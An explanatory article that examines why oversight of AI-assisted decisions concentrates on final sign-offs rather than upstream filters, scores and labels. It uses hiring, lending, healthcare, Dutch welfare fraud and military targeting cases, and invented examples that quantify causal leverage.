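# Why oversight of AI is placed at final decisions rather than at the earlier steps that shape them

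## What is an endpoint, and what comes before it?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring a process that uses AI, with the authority and means to correct it. Companies and governments tend to apply it at a visible moment, such as a manager's signature on a decision, the release of a new model, or a model's score on a final test. Earlier steps, many of them automated, filter and score cases and determine what the last step has to work with. Several recent studies suggest that these steps get less scrutiny than their influence warrants.

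### Hiring, stage by stage

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) divide recruitment into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. They interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025, and catalogued the AI functions in the hiring software mentioned in those interviews.

| Stage | What people do | What the software can do |
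|---|---|---|
| Job design | A hiring manager defines the role and its requirements | Write the job description |
| Sourcing | Recruiters advertise the job or approach candidates | Search and filter candidate databases |
| Screening | Recruiters compare applications with the requirements | Filter, match and rank applicants |
| Interviewing | Recruiters and managers talk to candidates | Write questions, summarise answers, score interviews |
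| Offering | A hiring manager chooses someone and makes an offer | None |

AI has a function at every stage of hiring except the one at which a person commits the company to a hire. Recruiters in the study overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. But one director said his team uses Google's Gemini model to transcribe its conversations with hiring managers and turn them into interview questions and scoring rubrics. The team once used a rubric without reviewing it, and an item that didn't belong there skewed the ranking of candidates. Another recruiter said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants an AI agent had passed, but she still felt in control because she remained the person responsible.

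The evidence comes from 22 people recalling their own work, and nobody measured how much a rubric or a summary changed who was hired. Surati and colleagues leave open whether the arrangement is a problem.

Interviews also cannot show how many applicants an early step removes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) counts them in the records of about 4.2 million applications, made from December 2018 to December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics used to measure traits such as altruism and appetite for risk. For each client, the vendor trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored every applicant from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not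 recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5. Since a position drew 2,404 applications on average, a hiring manager was unlikely to consider those people any further. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use as good examples.

Bommasani and colleagues treat a "do not recommend" as a rejection. They have to assume this because the dataset contains recommendations but not the employers' final choices. The assumption is reasonable at such volumes.

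Employers in Britain automate at much the same stages. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to more than 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that automation tends to come early, before candidates have direct contact with a human. One company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles, and gives everyone who meets the basic requirements a personality assessment. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's summary of the inquiry, concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so this conclusion is based only on employers willing to talk and does not give a national rate.

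### Endpoints and upstream steps

A pipeline here is the ordered series of steps, human and automated, that leads from inputs to an outcome. The endpoint is the last visible step before the outcome takes effect. An upstream step is any earlier step that shapes what reaches the endpoint or how people judge what reaches it. In hiring, for example, a filter changes which candidates reach the manager, while a rubric changes what the manager counts as a good answer from the same candidates. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that authority often begins before any final decision, when need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score.

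The endpoint of a process depends on how one defines the process. A company may say that its hiring process ends with an offer, but for an applicant whose file nobody opens, it ended when the application was scored. Courts face the same choice, and the EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

An endpoint can be a decision about a person, such as a rejection, a loan refusal or a diagnosis, or it can be the release of a product, when a developer lets others use what it has built. Hiring software can involve both. Release follows the developer's many choices about data, training targets and thresholds, and the customer then makes a further series of choices. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that puts a system on the market is its provider and the organisation that uses it is a deployer. Baum and Laux (2026), in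 *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that the deployer's whole cycle of setting up, using and inspecting a system takes place while the provider is still responsible for it. The provider's endpoint is therefore an upstream step for the deployer, and an employer that inspects only its own process will start looking after the vendor has made most of the technical choices.

The remaining kind of endpoint is the final score on a test. Somebody must first choose what to measure, which cases to include, and at what level to combine the results. The pymetrics data show how much that last choice can affect the result. US guidance on employment discrimination flags a selection procedure when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5%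 of Black applicants, a ratio of about 0.90, which passes. An earlier analysis by the vendor's researchers had pooled the data in this way and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues ran the test separately for each position, as the US guidelines require, and 10.62% of positions failed it for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants had gone to those positions.

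An average can hide racial disparities even when it is calculated correctly. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' account for a general audience, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns cancel out in the pooled score, so a regulator who checked only that score would have found no problem with the vendor.

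### Gates and corrective roles

We can know that a human is present at an endpoint and still know little about what they do there. The usual terms describe the person's position relative to a loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard definitions: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

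Baum and Laux think the metaphor obscures more than it clarifies, and they replace it with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process produces no output, the person is a gate. If the output appears anyway, but the person could have stopped, altered or overridden it, the person has a corrective role, outside the default process. Levels 5 and 6 of an influential scale of automation show the difference. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more step in machine authority, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind, because at level 6 the process produces an output even if the human does nothing.

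A gate makes a person's approval necessary for the decision, but that alone does not make the person an overseer, so a gate is not necessarily the stronger safeguard. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for people who are prepared for the job and in a position to monitor the process consciously and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who must press "approve" on every case and does so without independent judgement (rubber-stamping) may be in a position to do this, but meets none of the other conditions.

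The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes such a gate. A recruiting manager sees each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice starts with the greens, looks at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked to reject each candidate. It contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, has the CVs to hand, and then decides on each person. Both recruiters may be using the same software. The ICO adds that a successful candidate can get real human judgement while a rejected one in the same hiring round gets none.

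Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as corrective, so being a gate in a process is not enough to make someone an overseer of it. The careful recruiter is a gate and also seems to oversee the tool well, which is possible on their account because one person can hold both roles. The recruiter is an overseer because they can see that a score is wrong and set it aside, not because their signature is required. Baum and Laux also warn that the two roles conflict, since someone whose work keeps the process running can lose the distance needed to criticise it.

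An AI system can be corrected at three times. In advance, a person sets limits on what the system may do. During operation, a person watches outputs and can intervene before they take effect. After operation, a person reviews logs or runs an audit, and any change applies to later cases. The category depends on whether decisions have taken effect, so even a weekly review counts as correction during operation if the company holds its decisions until the review is over. Only correction during operation can change the result for a particular applicant in the current round. An audit can help next year's applicants, and a limit set in advance affects everyone who comes after it.

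Correction in advance resembles ordinary design, but Baum and Laux distinguish the two. Correction must concern a live process in a specific setting, and somebody must be able to inspect the results and revise the limits. An employer who picks 50 model employees once has made a design choice. If the employer later studies the resulting recommendations and changes the list, that change corrects the process well before anyone signs off on a decision.

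The ICO takes a narrower view of upstream work because its rule concerns individual decisions. Hiring managers and psychologists often help configure the models that generate fit scores, but the ICO does not count this as meaningful involvement in a decision, because it happens long before anyone decides about a real person and cannot change a specific outcome. That is sensible for such a rule, but configuration can still be important, since one choice can change the odds for thousands of applicants.

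*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example to show how corrective roles might be spread along a pipeline. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, and this can lower their ratings. The hiring manager receives a warning when a transcript looks unreliable and can ignore that applicant's rating, but is unlikely to notice that a whole group is scoring low. A technician watches how ratings shift between groups over time, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness. The technician and the compliance officers can each stop the rating module altogether. Gaube and colleagues note that problems might still be missed because there are many applicants and little time.

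### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim to test is that oversight concentrates on endpoints even where earlier steps matter more. It combines a claim about where people with authority look with a claim about causal leverage, which is how much an outcome would change if someone made a feasible change to one step while the other steps kept following the same rules. Either claim could be true without the other. Even if both are true, they don't settle where oversight should go, because a step can have great leverage and still be a poor place for a check.

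Upstream checks with real power would count against the half of the claim about attention if they were common, and some do exist. The vendor pymetrics aims to remove group disparities from each model it builds. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers found such a constraint in the training of all seven models they inspected. A few of the employers who spoke to the ICO regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias, though many had not fully assessed fairness. Pymetrics' efforts did not prevent the disparities at single positions, so upstream checks can fail too.

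The claim about leverage would be much weaker if people at the endpoint regularly overturned the results of earlier steps. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on hiring with fewer applications, in which candidates from the bottom half of a ranking could still reach the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time, so reviewers did much more than approve the ranking. This suggests that the number of applications may determine whether reviewers treat a ranking as advice or as a final decision, and that findings from mass recruitment may not apply to a small firm with few applicants.

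The claim would also weaken if people who read every file would have rejected the same candidates. An early, automatic step does not necessarily have much influence on who is hired. Many employers start with what recruiters call "kill questions", which automatically reject anyone who gives the wrong yes-or-no answer. If the question is whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the country, dropping it would change almost nothing, because the employer could not hire that person later either. A kill question can also ask about a required qualification. Its influence then depends on whether the job really needs that qualification, which someone decided when designing the job.

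## How can one tell which step drives an outcome?

One can judge how much a kill question affects the outcome by imagining the process without it and tracing the consequences through the later steps. This requires stating exactly what changes and what stays the same.

### Changing one rule at a time

Each step of a pipeline can be described as a rule that turns the information reaching it into an output. A filter turns an application into "pass" or "decline", and a loan officer turns a file into "approve" or "refuse". Let X be the output of a step, Z the information the step uses, and Y the outcome of interest, such as the number of creditworthy people who are refused a loan. If g is a new rule for the step, the causal leverage of that change is

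L(g) = E(Y | do(X = g(Z))) − E(Y)

E is the expected, or average, value. The first term is the average outcome if g replaced the step's present rule, and the second is the average outcome under the present rule. The other steps keep their rules, but their outputs may change, since an officer who receives different files will make different decisions by the same standards.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 1994) treats a process as a set of mechanisms, and an elementary intervention overrides one of them and leaves the others unchanged. The simplest intervention fixes a variable at one value, for example by approving everybody. Pearl also defines the kind used here, which sets the variable by a new rule based on other information.

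The notation separates intervening from observing. Someone can learn about an incoming storm by reading a barometer, but not by setting its needle by hand. Similarly, a low default rate among the loans an officer approved doesn't show that the officer's judgement lowered it, because the filter may have already removed the risky applicants.

The formula rests on a family of philosophical theories that treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. In an influential version that the philosopher James Woodward published in 2003, an intervention on a step must affect the outcome only through that step, and must not coincide with another change that affects the outcome. If a bank relaxes its filter and tells its officers to be stricter in the same week, the resulting number of refusals does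 not measure the filter's leverage.

A step's leverage depends on how the step is changed, so steps should be compared using changes that somebody could actually make. In statistics, *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026) similarly notes that interventions which assign everyone the same treatment can be unrealistic or ill-defined. The review *Incremental causal effects* (2021) suggests that changing the probability of a treatment is perhaps closest to what people can do in many applications. For example, a bank can't make its officers infallible, but training might make them less likely to refuse a good applicant.

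Leverage also differs from necessity. A gate such as the officer's signature is necessary for every loan, but so are the filter and the bank's electricity supply, which means we cannot rank the steps by necessity. If the officer signs every file that arrives, replacing the signature with automatic approval would change no outcome, so that change has zero leverage. If the officer instead reviewed each file carefully, many outcomes might change, so a step that contributes nothing today can still be worth improving. A supervisor who can veto automatic approvals is not necessary for any of them, yet has leverage whenever using the veto differently would change who gets a loan.

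### Two lenders

An invented example shows how to compare the leverage of two steps in a decision. A lender receives 1,000 loan applications, 600 from people who would repay and 400 from people who would default. An automatic filter declines some applicants, and a loan officer decides on the rest. The goal is to reduce the number of wrongful refusals, meaning refusals of people who would have repaid.

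At Lender A, the filter declines 180 of the 600 good applicants. The other 420 reach the officer, who wrongly refuses 10% of them, or 42. That makes 222 wrongful refusals. Halving the officer's error rate would prevent 21 of them. Halving the filter's error rate would send 90 more good applicants to the officer, who would refuse 9, so it would prevent 81. Even a perfect officer would leave 180 wrongful refusals, because those applicants never reach the officer.

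Lender B has the same two steps in the same order, but its filter is less strict and its officer is less accurate. The filter declines 30 good applicants, and the officer wrongly refuses 20% of the remaining 570.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants the filter declines | 180 of 600 | 30 of 600 |
| Good applicants the officer refuses | 42 of 420 | 114 of 570 |
| Total wrongful refusals | 222 | 144 |
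| People saved by halving the officer's error rate | 21 | 57 |
| People saved by halving the filter's error rate | 81 | 12 |
| Wrongful refusals left with a perfect officer | 180 | 30 |

The filter comes first at both lenders, but its leverage is almost four times the officer's at Lender A and about a fifth of the officer's at Lender B.

The comparison also depends on halving both error rates. If the filter wrongly declines a share a of good applicants, and the officer wrongly refuses a share b of those who pass, the number of wrongful refusals is 600 × (a + (1 − a) × b). At Lender A, taking one percentage point off the filter's error rate prevents 5.4 wrongful refusals, not very different from the 4.2 prevented by taking one point off the officer's. Most of the gap between 81 and 21 comes from halving, which takes 15 points off the filter's rate and only 5 off the officer's. If eliminating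 the officer's errors cost the same as taking 5 points off the filter's rate, the bank should start with the officer, because that would prevent 42 wrongful refusals instead of 27.

The calculation also assumes that the officer would refuse 10% of the 90 good applicants whom a better filter lets through. The definition of leverage keeps the officer's rule constant, but the same rule can produce a different error rate for these 90 people, who may look weaker on paper than those who pass today. Improving the filter would still save more people than improving the officer unless the officer refused at least 69 of the 90.

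In practice, the officer's rule may also change, for instance because more files leave less time for each. At Lender A, the benefit of the better filter would disappear if the officer's error rate rose from 10% to about 26%. Leverage is the effect of changing one step alone, so anyone planning a reform also has to estimate how people at the other steps will react.

### Choosing the outcome, and dividing the blame

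A lender might also measure bad loans. Suppose that Lender A's filter lets through 200 of the 400 applicants who would default, and the officer refuses 160 of those, leaving 40 bad loans. Halving the share of would-be defaulters that the filter misses would cut bad loans to 20, and so would halving the share that the officer misses. The two changes have the same effect because a bad loan has to get past both steps, whereas either step alone can cause a wrongful refusal. Replacing the officer with automatic approval would prevent 42 wrongful refusals but raise bad loans from 40 to 200. Someone who counted only wrongful refusals might conclude that the lender would do better without the officer.

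Many feasible changes reduce one kind of error and increase the other. If Lender A lowers the filter's cut-off, the filter might decline 90 good applicants instead of 180, but let through 300 bad ones instead of 200. The lender would then wrongly refuse 81 fewer applicants and make 20 more bad loans. To compare such results, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) weights one kind of error and adds it to the other. On that measure, the lower cut-off is better if a wrongful refusal counts at least a quarter as much as a bad loan.

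Statistics cannot determine how much weight each kind of error should get. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that bad loans most directly hurt the lender, while wrongful refusals most directly hurt the applicant. A bank and a consumer regulator could therefore agree on all the statistics and still disagree about which step to fix.

The effects of separate improvements also don't add up. At Lender A, a perfect filter would prevent 162 wrongful refusals and a perfect officer 42, which makes 204, but both together would prevent all 222. The other 18 are good applicants whom the filter declines and the officer would also have refused, so neither improvement helps them without the other. If the bank fixes the officer first, it prevents 42 refusals, and fixing the filter then prevents 180. If it fixes the filter first, the filter accounts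 for 162 and the officer for 60. Anyone who says that the filter causes a certain percentage of the wrongful refusals therefore has to choose how to divide up the 18 shared cases.

### When the officer also sees the score

The calculations so far treat the officer's judgement as independent of the filter. In practice, the filter may use a score that the officer also sees, so the score can influence a refusal in two ways. Its effect is direct when the cut-off removes an applicant, and indirect when a file passes but its low score makes the officer more doubtful.

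Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives exact definitions. The total effect of a change includes everything downstream of it. The natural direct effect is what the change would do if the intermediate step behaved as it would have without the change. The natural indirect effect is what would happen if the original cause stayed the same and only the intermediate step behaved as if the change had happened. In Pearl's example of sex discrimination in hiring, the direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect is the change if men, as a group, had the same qualifications as women.

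Suppose that Lender A's officer would wrongly refuse only 5% of good applicants, instead of 10%, if the score were not on the file. The bank can then make three different changes:

| Change at Lender A | Wrongful refusals | People saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cut-off, hide the score from the officer | 201 | 21 |
| Drop the cut-off, still show the officer the score | 60 | 162 |
| Stop using the score altogether | 30 | 192 |

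Hiding the score isolates the mediated effect, and dropping the cut-off isolates the direct effect. The two effects sum to 183, nine fewer than the total effect, because nine of the good applicants whom the cut-off removes would otherwise have been refused because of the score's influence on the officer. Counting refusals by who issued them would attribute 42 to the officer, although half result from the score. Leverage as defined above includes both effects, because the score changes while the officer's way of responding to it stays the same.

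The gap can be much larger than nine. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. Giving the drug while holding aspirin at zero has no effect, and neither does giving aspirin without the drug, yet a patient given the drug also takes aspirin and recovers. The partial effects are guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear models, where the effect of one variable does not depend on the level of another. A score that matters mainly when an officer is already in doubt would not fit such a model.

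Researchers can isolate the effect a recommendation has through a person's decision by randomising whether that person sees it. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with real cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a first hearing chooses between cash bail and release without a deposit. A risk assessment based on age and criminal history recommends one of the two. In the trial's interim data, the judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly selected cases but not in another 943. The researchers assumed that defendants didn't know whether the judge had seen it, so the recommendation could affect their later behaviour only through the judge's decision.

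In this court, seeing the recommendation had a modest effect on the judge's decisions, which matched it in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. The rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly. Experiments on deference to AI advice in other settings also study how recommendations affect outcomes through people's decisions.

### Refused applicants have no repayment record

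The invented figures assume that someone knows which refused applicants would have repaid, but a real lender does not know this. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes data in which earlier decisions determine whose outcomes anyone can observe. Its example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. Doctors establish the disease status only of patients they select for a definitive test, so estimates of diagnostic accuracy based on those patients can be wrong.

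Lender A's records contain 418 loans, of which 40 defaulted, and 380 applicants whom the filter declined. In the example, 180 of the declined applicants would have repaid, but the loan records would look the same if all or none of them would have. Because every borrower passed the filter, outcome data collected at the endpoint cannot show how many good applicants the filter turned away, however closely it is studied.

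A lender can easily learn from such data that it approved too many people, but has trouble learning that it refused too many. D'Amour recalls consulting for a company that wanted to improve its microlending decisions with machine learning. When the model rejected someone the human loan officers had approved, the company could check the model's decision against repayment data. It had no such data for people the officers had refused, so it couldn't check whether the model was right to approve some of them.

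Researchers have found ways around the problem for human decisions, often by using differences in leniency. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which starts with the cases that the most lenient decision-maker approved, whose outcomes are known. A model then rejects the riskiest of these until its approval rate matches that of a stricter colleague, and the researchers compare the two failure rates. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) relies partly on the nearly random assignment of bail cases to judges. One of its simulations suggests that decisions based on an algorithm's predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without more jailing, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime.

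Comparing officers does not help measure the effect of a filter that screens applicants before any officer sees them. Even the most lenient officer at Lender A has never approved anyone the filter declined.

A randomised trial can compare two procedures even when some outcomes are missing. If a lender splits its applicants at random between the procedures, each group should contain about the same number of people who would repay. If one procedure leads to 30 more repaid loans, it must have wrongly refused about 30 fewer people. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that such a trial can measure the difference between two procedures, though not the total number of wrongful refusals under each. The random split must come before the step being studied. If a lender randomises only the files that have passed its filter, it can study its officers' decisions but cannot measure the filter's effect.

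Without a trial, exact answers depend on assumptions about who gets approved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded information, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay, and that applicants of every kind have some chance of approval. A human officer may violate the first assumption by reacting to an unrecorded detail from a conversation. An automatic filter's inputs are usually all on record, but a strict cut-off violates the second assumption because nobody below it can be approved.

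The lender could still look at borrowers just above the cut-off. If nearly all of them repay, the applicants just below it are probably good risks too, but this is weak evidence about applicants far below it. Unless the lender lets a random few of those applicants through, it has no repayment data to check whether the filter was right to reject them. An employer has the same problem with applicants whom a hiring model scores too low to interview, because it never sees how they would have done the job.

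## What happens when the harm is made before the reviewed decision?

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A hospital can learn more about the patients whom a risk score did not flag, because it continues to treat them and its records show how ill they are. Researchers in the United States used such records to trace a racial disparity to a choice that a software company had made before any doctor looked at a patient.

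### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

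The manufacturer first chose each patient's total medical spending in the coming year as the "label", the quantity the algorithm would predict. It then trained the algorithm on insurance claims, leaving out race. At the hospital, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for enrolment automatically. For those above the 55th, primary care doctors received background information and considered whether the programme would help.

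The doctors therefore reviewed individual cases near the end of the process. The Society of Actuaries had also evaluated ten of the industry's most widely used algorithms, including this one, but it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The algorithm treated Black and white patients almost equally by that standard. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

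Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the scores with how ill patients were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients. They point to barriers that poor patients face even when insured, such as transport and childcare, and to a history of mistrust and unequal treatment. An accurate prediction of spending therefore ranked Black patients below white patients who were equally ill.

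The study's best-known result is that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not from a retrained algorithm. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

They also trained three new algorithms that differed only in the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% of patients were Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for the number of chronic conditions that flared up. When the label was chronic conditions instead of total cost, the selected group accounted for less of the hospital's spending (12.1% instead of 16.5%) but more of its active chronic illness (14.8% instead of 10.5%). A health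 system might hesitate to make that change if it mainly wants to save money, but it has little reason to hesitate if it wants to reach the sickest patients.

Doctors could have corrected the scores, so Obermeyer and colleagues compared actual enrolment with several simulated rules for filling the same number of places.

| How the programme fills its places | Black share of enrolled patients |
|---|---|
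| Actual enrolment, after doctors' review | 19.2% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% |

Actual enrolment differed by less than one percentage point from simulations of random choice among patients with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. The simulations leave out unrecorded influences on enrolment, and nobody had given the doctors a prediction of each patient's health, so the result does not show that the doctors were careless.

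With such a prediction, doctors making the final decision could have chosen the sickest patients at each score level. This would have raised the Black share to 26.9%, most of the way to the 29.2% that came from ignoring the original score. The label caused the disparity, but the hospital could have reduced it either by changing the label or by keeping the score and giving its doctors better information.

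Doctors also could not easily see the problem, because it was a difference between groups of patients with similar scores. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the same difficulty with the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospitalisations found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see how the model performed across a population.

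The manufacturer of the care management algorithm repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the training the same. With this one change, the manufacturer cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%, whereas case-by-case review at the hospital had barely reduced the disparity. The 84% refers only to the disparity in the scores, and Obermeyer and colleagues do not report how many more patients later got help or became healthier.

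### Choosing whom to investigate

Dutch authorities have used risk scores to select people for fraud checks. Officials still decide whether someone keeps a benefit, but being investigated is a burden even when that decision is right.

Even officials who make no mistakes cannot undo the harm caused by how files were selected for them. In an invented example, two districts each have 1,000 benefit claimants, 5% of whom have been overpaid. A score selects 200 files from the first district and 100 from the second, but within each district its choice is no better than random. The officials judge every file correctly and find 10 overpayments in the first district and 5 in the second. By then, 190 people in the first district and 95 in the second have gone through a needless investigation. The records also list twice as many overpayments in the first district, so anyone who counts overpayments without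 counting investigations will think the score was right to focus there.

In the childcare benefits scandal, very harsh decisions followed a risk score. Parents claimed an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and from 2013 the tax authority used a model to score the risk that a claim was wrong. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand. The authority could then stop the allowance and demand repayment, and parents could appeal to the courts.

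In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, and called this discriminatory. Amnesty International added in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff who reviewed a high-scoring claim did not learn why the model had given it that score, so they could not check the reason and reject it.

Much of the damage came later, when the authority reclaimed a whole year's allowance over small errors, such as missing proof that parents had paid part of their own contribution. A Dutch parliamentary committee described these recoveries in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020). It criticised ministers and officials, but also the parliament that had written the law and the administrative courts that had upheld the authority's reading of it for years. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and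 the government resigned in January 2021.

Some families came under suspicion for reasons other than the model. A fraud team stopped the allowance for whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 such families.

We can separate the two kinds of harm by changing one step at a time, as with the lenders. If the authority had picked claims for review by lottery, non-Dutch parents would have faced fewer checks, but small errors would still have ruined families. If the authority had kept the model but reclaimed only the money it had overpaid, the selection would still have discriminated, but the consequences would have been much smaller. Better oversight of the model alone could have changed who was at risk, but it could not have prevented the scandal, because how much families lost depended on the repayment rule.

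Rotterdam used a model to rank people who were already receiving welfare. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and reconstructed its scores, and Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) describes the findings. Speaking poor Dutch and appearing shy to a social worker both counted against people. One official's impression of a person could therefore help send them to another official for investigation. Residents didn't know whether or why they had been flagged, so they could hardly challenge the score.

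Rotterdam's audit office had warned in *Gekleurde technologie* (2021) that the city's use of algorithms could produce biased results, and the city suspended the model that year. The reconstruction is good evidence of how the model ranked people but weaker evidence about the final decisions, because a high score could lead to an investigation without any loss of benefits.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information about each welfare application, compared with 315 for Rotterdam's. According to its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city trained the model on historical data to estimate which applications needed further investigation. The training labels therefore depended partly on how officials had handled earlier cases. An enforcement employee checked each result, and the city analysed the model for bias before a live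 pilot in 2023.

Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the pilot in 2025. The city had disclosed several versions of the model and data on real applicants, according to the Pulitzer Center. The first version had wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, so the city adjusted the training data. In the pilot, the revised model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective and, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary, scrapped it.

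Authorities sometimes examine the steps before the final decision, as Amsterdam did. The city examined the scoring step, tried to repair it, tested the repair on live applications, and gave up when the results were poor. One test before launch was not enough, because the correction worked on past applications but not on new ones. The city learned this only because it kept comparing groups during the pilot.

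### Proposing a military target

Before a planned attack, analysts collect intelligence and nominate targets, staff check the nominations, and a commander decides whether to attack. Decision-support software can combine the intelligence and propose targets at the nomination step, while much of the public debate is about whether a human makes the final decision.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A program that proposes a target and waits for a human to approve it does not meet this definition, even if the commander sees only the options the program produced. The law of war still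 applies to any attack that follows.

Analysts disagree about whether the definition needs to change. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people read the directive as covering drones and munitions, although software increasingly chooses the targets. It proposes that the definition cover any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter wording instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no agreed international definition.

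CSIS's proposal would extend coverage to software that could order a strike by itself. But it keeps the words about human intervention, so it would still exclude software that can only nominate targets for approval. CSIS also wants the United States to adopt autonomous systems faster, so it is not arguing for restraint.

A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The government had not published the new version by late September, according to 谭's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

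Meanwhile, the armed forces were using AI more at the earlier step. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which CSIS describes as built for intelligence and targeting, a programme of record. According to Bloomberg's reading of internal documents, summarised in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), it approved a new targeting doctrine in April that allows AI a larger role in designating targets. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a newer tool meant to give commanders fresh target options within seconds.

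Legislators responded mainly with rules about the final decision. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A draft United Nations text would have gone further by requiring that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack and that systems work predictably and reliably. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that American and Russian diplomats had these provisions removed in September 2026. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

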